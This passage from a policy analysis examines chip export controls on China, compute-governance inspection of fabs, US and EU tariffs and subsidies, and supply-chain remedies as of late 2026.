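| October 2022 | Restricts sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
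| 2023 | Adds the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that Nvidia had made for China |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but announces in May that it will not enforce it |
| August 2025 | Allows sales of the weaker H20 in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of the H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of AI chips in foreign data centres |

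The January 2026 change covers the H200, AMD's MI325X and slower chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers. It must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from them. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Applications to sell faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

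Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not import. The new rule requires a licence to supply AI chips to a data centre anywhere that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The cutoff is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of a chip's speed. An H200 is rated at about 15,800, so the cutoff equals about 760 H200s. On the assumptions in the earlier table, these would take about 17 months to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations. The cutoff is therefore low enough to rule out most attempts to train a leading model on rented chips.

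Officials also addressed other routes through third countries. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a briefing by trade lawyers, explains that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too. The November rule added licence requirements for AI chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on.

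Enforcement has been incomplete. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be about 1.1 million H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each, enough for 27 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each if their owners could assemble large enough clusters. The estimate is hard to check, but even a quarter of that number would matter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore.

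The evidence that governments can detect large data centres is stronger than the evidence that they can track individual chips. Rented computing power is easier to control, because the data centre's owner can see who the customer is and cut off access. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and the government could hardly set such a deadline for chips already in China. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by moving their training to China. If it is right, the rule will reduce the computing power available to them but also move some of it out of foreign governments' sight.

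Governments may also want to know what companies do with their chips. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by having companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power devoted to developing new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent. They concede that companies could cheat a simple version of the system, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. A company could still leave undeclared chips out of the log, so this kind of accounting works best if someone has already counted the chips.

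### Dispersing production among allies or to rivals

New fabs outside Taiwan protect buyers against a war or an earthquake there, but they also increase the number of governments that must cooperate to control AI hardware. In 2019, a control system covering all logic chips below 10 nm would have needed the cooperation of only Taiwan and South Korea. Under ITRI's projection for 2029, a system covering nearly all chips of the newest generations would also need the United States, Japan and Ireland.

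Suppose each government has a 90 percent chance of keeping to an agreement, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them keep to it is 81 percent with two governments (0.9²) and 59 percent with five (0.9⁵). But each refusal does less damage when more countries share the capacity. Taiwan's refusal in 2019 would have left 92 percent of leading-edge capacity outside the agreement, while Ireland's in 2029 would leave out 4 percent. An agreement meant to slow the overall growth of AI could tolerate the loss of Ireland, but one meant to stop every dangerous project might not, because 4 percent of leading-edge capacity could supply several very large clusters.

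Dispersal among allies is less of a problem than it appears from these numbers, because the new fabs will use the same equipment, including EUV machines from ASML and many American tools. The United States also claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology under its foreign direct product rule, and the November 2026 rule kept that claim worldwide for AI chips. The United States could therefore restrict whom a Japanese fab sells to even if Japan objected, though the quarrel over ASML shows how much allies resent such methods. Ownership is also more concentrated than location, so TSMC's records would cover its fabs in both Arizona and Taiwan.

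Control is much harder to maintain when production spreads to rivals. The United States and its allies cannot influence how accelerators from Chinese fabs are used, and if China began exporting them in large numbers, other countries could also avoid American conditions. Chinese production is still too small for this, mainly because of the memory shortage. But China could support a few advanced projects without matching Nvidia's output, particularly if algorithms keep improving.

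This comparison assumes that China is outside the system. If China agreed to limits on AI chips, its fabs would also need inspection, and Chinese inspectors would presumably want the same access to fabs in Taiwan and Arizona. The United States would then have to give up some of its freedom to decide alone, which its current export controls do not require.

### Bargaining over chokepoints

Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control of a bottleneck can give a state power that does not come directly from military strength. China has its own bottlenecks in minerals and, to a lesser extent, in legacy chips, and could use them to demand looser controls on AI hardware. Events since 2025 give some support to this fear.

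The clearest trade came in July 2025, when the United States stopped requiring licences for sales of chip design software to China after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also reportedly held back other controls during that year's tariff talks. In that autumn's truce, the United States likewise suspended its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025), while China eased its curbs on minerals and Nexperia.

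Permission to sell the H200 is more ambiguous. President Trump announced it after a summit with Xi Jinping, but Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for it for months. The US government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. Some former officials objected that the earlier H20 arrangement traded national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions.

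Beijing then declined much of what Washington had offered. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia did not explain its decision and left further sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

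Several large Chinese internet companies had still received about 10,000 H200s each. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 39 days, or one of 10²⁶ in 13 months. But Beijing's refusal weakens the claim that a few supplying states can set conditions. A supplier can attach conditions only to chips the buyer wants, and Beijing seems willing to accept less computing power now to build up Chinese suppliers.

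China seems more interested in what it needs to make AI chips itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, it has reportedly pressed the United States to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory. Relaxing them would be a larger concession than selling finished H200s, because memory is the main limit on Huawei's production and getting more of it would help Huawei replace Nvidia. Chinese companies that use H200s still depend on Nvidia for the next generation.

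The November 2026 rule shows the limits of China's leverage. The United States closed the rental route eight days before China's suspension of its mineral export ban was due to expire. China threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension, though only for two months.

Most of this bargaining power came from minerals and magnets. Legacy chips entered the talks only through Nexperia, and China imposed that ban in response to a Dutch order, not to American controls on AI chips. No public evidence shows that the United States has loosened an AI chip rule to keep legacy chips flowing. It might do so if carmakers were close to stopping production, because their losses would be immediate and visible, while the effect of selling more AI chips to China would be uncertain and slow.

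### What inspectors would have to check at a fab

Export controls depend on suppliers refusing to sell. An international limit on AI chips would also have to satisfy each country that the others were not secretly making more than they declared. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the control of nuclear material, where inspectors keep accounts of uranium from the mine to the enrichment plant. For chips, the accounts would have to cover at least four things:

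1. **Fabs.** Inspectors would need a complete list of the fabs that can make the chips, which they could check against lithography companies' sales and service records.
2. **Designs.** A leading-edge fab also makes phone and computer processors, so inspectors would have to know which wafers carry AI chips. They could compare the masks in use with the designs that the fab has declared.
3. **Output.** They would have to count the working chips and account for the rejected ones.
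4. **Destinations.** Each chip would need an identity that inspectors could match to a register and later find in a data centre.

Inspectors would have to count individual chips, probably when the packaging plant tests them, because counting wafers is not accurate enough. Suppose a fab makes 20,000 wafers of accelerators a month, with room for 80 large chips on each. If inspectors knew the yield only to within 2 percentage points, the fab could divert 32,000 chips a month (20,000 × 80 × 0.02) without exceeding their margin of error. Within six weeks, it could divert more than the 39,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations.

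The rest of the supply chain offers useful checks. An H200 has six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a country that wanted to hide 32,000 similar accelerators would also have to hide 192,000 memory stacks and would need undeclared packaging capacity. The records of the fab, the memory maker and the packaging plant would all have to agree, so falsifying one company's records, which might be easy, would not be enough.

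Secrecy is a serious obstacle to inspection, because inspectors could learn a customer's design from a mask and the quality of the fab from its yield figures. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with warheads and developed "information barriers", which confirm that an object matches its declaration without revealing how it works. A comparable device for chips might examine a mask and report only whether it matched a declared design. Engineers would first have to build one that both the inspectors and the foundry trusted.

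#### Few advanced fabs, many older ones

Inspectors could realistically watch the world's leading-edge fabs. Only 48 fabs in the OECD's data can make advanced logic, compared with 475 that can make power chips. ASML also has to service its EUV machines regularly, so it knows where they are. Older fabs would be harder to watch because they use machines from several manufacturers, many of them second-hand, and often make many different products for hundreds of customers.

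Inspectors would not have to watch most older fabs closely. A country could hide production more easily in an old fab, but a data centre using the resulting chips would be much harder to hide. Matching the transistor count of 39,000 H100s would take 390,000 of Nvidia's largest 28 nm processors. These would use about 98 megawatts before cooling, compared with 27 megawatts for the H100s, and would still be slower for AI.

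Fabs that use immersion DUV machines to make 7 nm chips would be the hardest case for inspectors. Their chips are efficient enough for serious AI work, and the same machines can make legacy chips. Inspectors might therefore need access to fabs that make chips at roughly 28 nm and below, which would include many plants that have never made an AI chip.

Inspections at fabs would also come too late for chips that already exist. This matters less if production is growing quickly. If output doubled every year, a system that began now would cover three quarters of all AI chips ever made after two years. If growth stopped, undeclared older chips would remain important until they wore out or became obsolete.

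### Fairness and the durability of chokepoints

Control through concentrated supply gives a few countries power over a technology that affects everyone. The AI Diffusion Rule made this explicit by dividing the world into three groups. It exempted the United States and 18 partner countries from licensing, limited how much computing power companies could take to most others, and presumed that exports to China and Russia would be denied. Allies and industry protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule. The November 2026 rule has a similar, smaller imbalance. An American company can generally ship AI chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if it reports the shipment, while a Malaysian company needs one.

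Sastry and colleagues count the concentration of power among the main dangers of compute governance. They recommend limits on what regulators may demand, a right to challenge decisions in court, and controls that cover only the largest AI projects. These safeguards would help companies inside the controlling countries more than governments outside them. A country with no fabs and no say in the rules could reasonably see talk of AI safety as a cover for commercial advantage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does little to dispel this suspicion, because it describes the November rule's purpose as protecting American technology and security and does not mention reducing the dangers of AI for other countries.

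Supporters can reply that some control is better than none if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that most countries also had no part in designing the nuclear inspection system. But countries joined that system by treaty and received access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Export controls offer China nothing comparable, so Chinese leaders are more likely to see a later proposal for joint limits as another attempt to hold the country back.

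Using a chokepoint also encourages the target to work around it. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China would give it more reason to build a supply chain without the United States, and that this could eventually make it impossible to govern AI through hardware. China's refusal of H200s and its support for domestic equipment are consistent with that warning, but they do not prove that export controls caused the shift to domestic supply, because China had adopted self-reliance as a policy years before the October 2022 controls.

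China's chokepoints also weaken with use. Its curbs on gallium and on Nexperia's chips have already pushed buyers towards other sources, which take months or a few years to develop. EUV lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and Chinese companies still have no working substitute for mass production. If both sides keep using their chokepoints, China is likely to lose its leverage over minerals and simple chips before the United States and its allies lose theirs over the most advanced machines.

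## What tariffs and subsidies have achieved

The United States and Europe have tried to spread chip production mainly by taxing imports and subsidising new fabs. Subsidies have helped bring leading-edge production to Arizona, but they have done much less for mature nodes. American tariffs on Chinese chips miss most of the ones that enter the country, because they arrive inside finished goods.

### The tariffs on Chinese chips

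The United States has imposed a tariff on Chinese chips since 2018. The rate was 25 percent until January 2025, when it doubled to 50 percent. After the investigation into Chinese legacy chips, the United States added a second tariff in December 2025, initially at 0 percent. USTR will raise this second tariff on 23 June 2027 and must announce the new rate at least 30 days earlier.

Importers know when the 0 percent tariff is due to rise but not by how much, so they cannot yet work out whether leaving a Chinese foundry would save money. The eighteen months before the increase are also too short to build a new fab, which usually takes two and a half years. Companies that want to leave before then have to find room in existing fabs, many of which were nearly full in late 2026.

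Both tariffs apply to loose chips. The newer one covers 18 tariff codes, which include diodes, transistors, processors, memory, chip parts, blank wafers and the pure silicon used to make them, but no finished products. An American factory that solders Chinese chips onto circuit boards has to pay the tariffs, while a company that imports completed boards does not pay them on the chips attached.

A tariff on Chinese chips that doesn't cover chips inside finished goods can encourage manufacturers to leave the United States. Suppose an American company builds motor controllers that each contain $20 of Chinese chips. With a 50 percent tariff, it pays $10 in duty on the chips in each controller. A competitor that assembles the same controller in Mexico pays no American duty on the chips, so if the controller itself enters duty-free, the competitor has a $10 advantage. Finished goods from China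 often face other American tariffs, but these are the same whether the chips inside are Chinese or German, so they give manufacturers no reason to change the chips.

Rhodium Group concluded in 2024, when the rate was still 25 percent, that a tariff on the chip alone would do little to discourage American companies from buying Chinese chips. It suggested that the government could tax imported goods that contain them. The rate has since doubled, but the tariff still covers the same goods.

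#### Taxing chips inside finished goods

A duty on embedded chips would cost consumers very little. If a product contains $1,000 worth of chips and 1.3 percent of that value is Chinese, the share found in the Commerce Department's survey, the Chinese chips are worth $13. A 50 percent duty on them would add $6.50.

The duty could still affect which chips manufacturers buy, because their purchasing departments compare the prices of individual chips. If a Chinese chip costs 90 cents and its equivalent from elsewhere costs $1, the duty raises the price of the Chinese one to $1.35. The effect would depend mostly on whether customs officers and importers can tell which chips are Chinese. In the survey, 44 percent of companies did not know if they used any chips from Chinese-owned foundries.

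Tracing the chips in a product model costs about the same however many units the company sells. If the product contains 300 different chips, and checking each one takes an employee ten minutes at $60 an hour, the check costs $3,000. That is negligible for a phone that sells a million units, but it comes to $30 each for a hospital scanner that sells 100, several times the duty. Real checks would often take longer, because suppliers may refuse to name their foundries and sometimes switch foundries.

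Officials would also need a rule for chips that nobody can trace. If they treated these as non-Chinese, importers would have good reason not to ask where their chips were made. If they treated them as Chinese, and half the chips in the $1,000 example were untraceable, the duty would be at least $250. Taxing the whole product at a flat rate would be simpler, but an importer could then owe a large duty on a washing machine because of one cheap transistor.

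The federal purchasing ban that starts in December 2027 has the same problem, but the records contractors collect to comply with it could later make a duty on embedded chips easier to enforce.

### The 25 percent tariff and the plan for a wider one

In January 2026, President Trump imposed a separate 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips from any country. He used Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), includes the Commerce Department's finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 percent of those it needs.

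The 25% US semiconductor tariff covers only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, and products that contain them (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). It exempts chips for repairs, research, startups, government, consumer products, civilian industry and American data centres. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, it falls on chips that are not intended for use in the United States.

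The tariff therefore works mainly as an export tax on chips such as the H200s that Nvidia sends to China through the United States. American customs normally refunds duties on goods that leave the country again, but the proclamation does not allow these refunds.

Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that the data-centre exemption let $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units enter the United States almost untouched by the tariff in the first half of 2026. A 25 percent duty on all of them would have come to about $35.8 billion.

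The administration has been planning broader chip tariffs as a second phase. *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* (Tom's Hardware, August 2026) summarised a Politico report that the administration might extend the duties to products built with chips and end the January exemptions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured giving each company a duty-free import quota based on the production it had committed to the United States. A week later he confirmed the general approach, saying "if you build here, you don't pay" (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

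The January trade agreement with Taiwan already contains such a quota. Mondaq's *Trump administration adopts a dual track approach* says the preferential treatment depends on verified growth in American capacity. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import 2.5 times the planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and 1.5 times once the fab is finished. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The finished fab would add 20,000 of its own, so the company's duty-free supply would stay at 50,000. The quota therefore gives a company a reason to start a fab but little extra reason to finish it quickly.

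Technology companies want to keep the data-centre exemption. Stan cites an estimate by their trade group, the CCIA, that ending it would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. The group's members would pay much of the duty, so the estimate may be high, but the import figures show that the sums are large. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data-centre market by 1 July 2026, but had not published one by late August.

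#### Where the plans stand in December 2026

The administration had not issued the wider chip tariff by early December. On 4 December, Trump said that companies without American factories could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*).

On 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had excess manufacturing capacity that harmed American commerce, and it has proposed a separate set of tariffs in response. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) lists ceilings of 20 percent for most Chinese goods and 15 percent for goods from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union, but Lee gives 25 percent for South Korea. None of these tariffs is in force, and the public can comment until 5 January 2027. They may not affect chips much, since the proposal for Japan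 excludes goods covered by Section 232 tariffs, including semiconductors, according to 日本時事新聞's *米USTR、日本製品に最大15％の関税案 通商法301条で「過剰生産」と判定* (2026).

### The case for tariffs and the case against

Supporters of tariffs on Chinese chips think the tariffs could keep other producers in business at a modest cost to consumers, as the $6.50 example suggests. The argument applies better to standard parts such as power MOSFETs than to microcontrollers.

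Supporters of wider tariffs see them as a way to attract investment. TSMC has repeatedly raised its planned investment in Arizona while facing tariff threats. Cirrone (2026), in *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*, put the total at $265 billion in late November. A week later, Stimson (2026), in *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment*, reported a further $100 billion, for a potential $365 billion, though this total may double-count the $100 billion that TSMC added in July. Tariffs are probably one reason for these plans, but TSMC also has more AI orders than it can fill and American customers who want a second location. Its Arizona fabs will make advanced chips, so they will not reduce dependence on Chinese legacy chips.

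Scott Kennedy and Claire Reade argue in *Section 301 Tariffs and China* (2026) that the recent Section 301 tariffs face legal hurdles, have not achieved their intended economic results, and make it harder for the United States and its allies to act together against China's trade practices.

The legal objection to chip tariffs is probably the weakest. USTR spent a year investigating the industry, and in 2025 an American appeals court upheld earlier Section 301 tariffs on China. The economic objection is much stronger. Since the 50 percent tariff took effect, SMIC and Hua Hong have filled their fabs and raised their prices. SMIC sells mainly to customers in China, and an American tariff on chips imported on their own, rather than inside finished products, hardly affects them.

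The November findings support the objection about allies, because in them USTR accuses Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the EU of the same kind of practice as China. Lee reports that USTR criticised the concentration of memory production in South Korea, whose companies have more than 70 percent of the DRAM market. *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (Gundermann, 2026) concludes that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to reduce excess capacity worldwide.

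Some people who generally support Trump's trade policy also oppose broad chip tariffs. *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs* (Bucci, 2026) warns that they could raise defence costs, create bottlenecks and help China. Chinese analysts quoted in *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026) say that tariffs alone are unlikely to reshape such a global industry. That article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion, but American fabs do still depend on foreign machines and materials.

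### What the subsidies have built

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion for factories. Companies can also claim a tax credit for building and equipping a factory. In 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. The credit matters more than the grants for the largest projects. TSMC's grant of $6.6 billion is 4 percent of the $165 billion that, as of 2025, it planned to spend in Arizona.

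Most of the grant money went to advanced chips. By January 2025, the Commerce Department had agreed to give Intel, TSMC and Samsung about $19.2 billion between them. The two largest awards for mature nodes, to Texas Instruments and GlobalFoundries, totaled $3.1 billion. In August 2025, the Trump administration exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for shares, which gave the government about a tenth of the company.

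| Project | Main products | Public support agreed or planned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm and newer logic | $6.6 billion | First fab open, more under construction |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A logic | Part of $7.9 billion for four states | Open |
| Intel, Ohio | Leading-edge logic | Part of the same award | Delayed from 2025 to 2030 or 2031 |
| Samsung, Texas | 2 nm logic | $4.7 billion | Delayed from 2024 to 2026 or later |
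| Texas Instruments, Texas and Utah | Analogue chips, 28 to 130 nm | $1.6 billion | First new Texas fab opened in December 2025 |
| Microchip, Colorado and Oregon | Microcontrollers | $162 million | Company suspended its application in 2024 |
| ESMC, Germany | Logic, 12 to 28 nm | €5 billion | Under construction, due to open in 2027 |
| Infineon, Germany | Power and analogue chips | €920 million | Production planned to start in 2026 |
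| STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries, France | Mature logic | €2.9 billion | Stalled |
| Intel, Germany | Leading-edge logic | €9.9 billion | Cancelled in 2025 |

The US CHIPS Act has helped at the leading edge. In 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group projected that the United States would have 14 percent of the world's total chipmaking capacity in 2032, compared with 8 percent without the act. The association had lobbied for the subsidies, and the projection assumed that companies would keep to their plans, so the gain may turn out smaller.

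Progress at mature nodes depended more on the market. Microchip suspended its subsidy application when customers had too many chips in stock, and then closed a fab in Arizona. Wolfspeed never received the $750 million the government had proposed for its silicon carbide plants, and went through bankruptcy in 2025. Texas Instruments kept building through the slump, and its new fab opened about three and a half years after construction began, just before the shortage of 2026. Unlike most mature-node companies, the company has large profits from existing products.

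The European Chips Act, in force since September 2023, aims to mobilise €43 billion of public and private money and raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20 percent by 2030. The European Court of Auditors (2025) found that the EU was very unlikely to meet this target, citing the European Commission's own forecast of 11.7 percent, up from 9.8 percent in 2022. National governments provide most of the subsidies, so the Commission can do little to steer the money towards the chips Europe lacks.

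Europe's surviving projects are mainly at mature nodes, which suits its car and machinery makers better than Intel's leading-edge fab would have. Europe's subsidies therefore address dependence on Chinese chips more directly than America's do, though on a much smaller scale than China's expansion.

#### Cost gaps with Asia

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that building and running a new fab for ten years cost about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37 to 50 percent more than in China. They attributed 40 to 70 percent of the difference to other governments' incentives. If construction and equipment make up half the American cost, a 35 percent tax credit would reduce the total by about 17.5 percent, from 1.3 times to about 1.07 times the cost in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore.

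Recent prices suggest a smaller gap for advanced chips. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost 5 to 20 percent more than those from Taiwan. AI companies can easily afford that premium, but buyers of cheap diodes may not be able to.

A new mature-node fab anywhere also has to compete with fabs whose machines are already paid for. ESMC, a joint venture of TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP, is spending about €10 billion on a fab in Dresden with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month. Over ten years at full capacity, it would make 4.8 million wafers, so construction and equipment would cost about €2,080 per wafer. A €5 billion subsidy cuts this to about €1,040.

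#### Limits on subsidised companies in China

Under Commerce Department rules, recipients of CHIPS Act funding face limits on expanding in China for ten years. A recipient may increase an existing legacy fab's capacity there by up to 10 percent. It may expand further or build a new legacy fab only if at least 85 percent of the output ends up in products used in China. The department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks its agreement.

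The 85 percent test is stricter than it sounds because Chinese factories export so many of their products. The European chipmaker would fail it, because about half its shipments to China went into products for Western buyers. The limits stop companies from using American money to deepen dependence on fabs in China, but they do not slow SMIC or Hua Hong, which receive no American subsidies.

### Stockpiles, purchase commitments and joint action

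Stockpiles can help within days, whereas a fab takes years to build. A year's supply of a simple part would last while a replacement was qualified, even if that was slow. But building stocks during a shortage makes the shortage worse, so the slump of 2023 to 2025 was a much better time to buy. If every buyer increased its stock from one month's supply to six over a year, orders that year would rise by about 42 percent (5 ÷ 12). Fabs that already use 90 percent of their capacity could not fill those orders.

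Governments have so far done more to stockpile minerals than chips, partly because many manufacturers can use the same gallium, while a particular microcontroller may suit only one. In February 2026, the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a mineral reserve worth about $12 billion. Such a reserve would help fabs outside China withstand a new gallium ban, but it would not help a carmaker that lacks a Chinese-packaged transistor.

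Purchase commitments make building a fab less risky. If ESMC used only 60 percent of its capacity, its unsubsidised construction and equipment costs would rise from about €1,040 to €1,740 per wafer. Customers who commit to enough orders to keep the fab full therefore save it €700 per wafer, which is probably more than the typical 10 percent discount at a Chinese foundry. General Motors made this kind of agreement with GlobalFoundries in 2023, for chips made in New York. Bosch, Infineon and NXP have gone further and each own a tenth of ESMC.

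Long contracts shift the risk of weak demand from the fab to the buyer. Many companies signed them during the 2021 shortage, then tried to renegotiate when demand fell. Governments could share that risk by guaranteeing part of the orders, which would cost taxpayers little if demand stayed strong but a lot if it weakened.

Allies could make all these measures more effective. The United States uses only about a quarter of the world's chips, so if it alone shunned Chinese ones, Chinese fabs could still sell to everyone else. Rhodium Group describes possible G7 measures, including coordinated industrial policy, gradual quotas and outright bans. It warns that restrictions have to match the pace at which other fabs can supply the chips. Allies could also agree to build different types of fab, since there might be another glut if several governments subsidised the same type.

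### Matching remedies to risks

| Remedy | Risk it helps with most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty on loose Chinese chips | Price competition for chips sold directly to American factories | Misses chips inside imported goods |
| Duty on Chinese chips in finished goods | Gradual growth of dependence on Chinese fabs | Needs reliable tracing |
| Tariff on chips from all countries | Too little production in the United States | Raises the price of chips from allies too |
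| Subsidies for advanced fabs | War or blockade of Taiwan | Take years to reduce the risk |
| Subsidies for mature fabs and packaging | Long Chinese export ban | Plants may lose money in a slump |
| Stockpiles | Short or selective ban, earthquake | Run out in a long crisis |
| Purchase commitments | Too few customers for new fabs outside China | Buyers pay if demand falls |

Packaging deserves more of the subsidies than it has received, because neither a new wafer fab nor a tariff on Chinese-made wafers would have prevented the Nexperia shortage.

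Some of these remedies work against each other. A tariff on chips from all countries would raise the price of the Taiwanese, Japanese and European legacy chips that American buyers need as replacements for Chinese ones. The January proclamation also allows for later tariffs on chipmaking equipment. If a new $10 billion fab needed $3.5 billion of imported machines, a 25 percent duty on them would add $875 million, more than half of Texas Instruments' grant.

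Ending the data-centre exemption could have a similar effect. TSMC is expanding in Arizona mainly to meet demand from American data centres, and a duty that slowed their construction would weaken that demand. Until Arizona can make and package many more accelerators, data-centre operators would have to pay the duty or build elsewhere.

Export controls can also hinder investment in the United States. SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to spend about $45 billion on two flash-memory plants in New York, partly with money from its fab in Dalian, China. Lee reports that Solidigm cancelled the plants after SK Hynix struggled to get American permission to ship more chipmaking equipment to Dalian. The controls may also have limited memory production in China.
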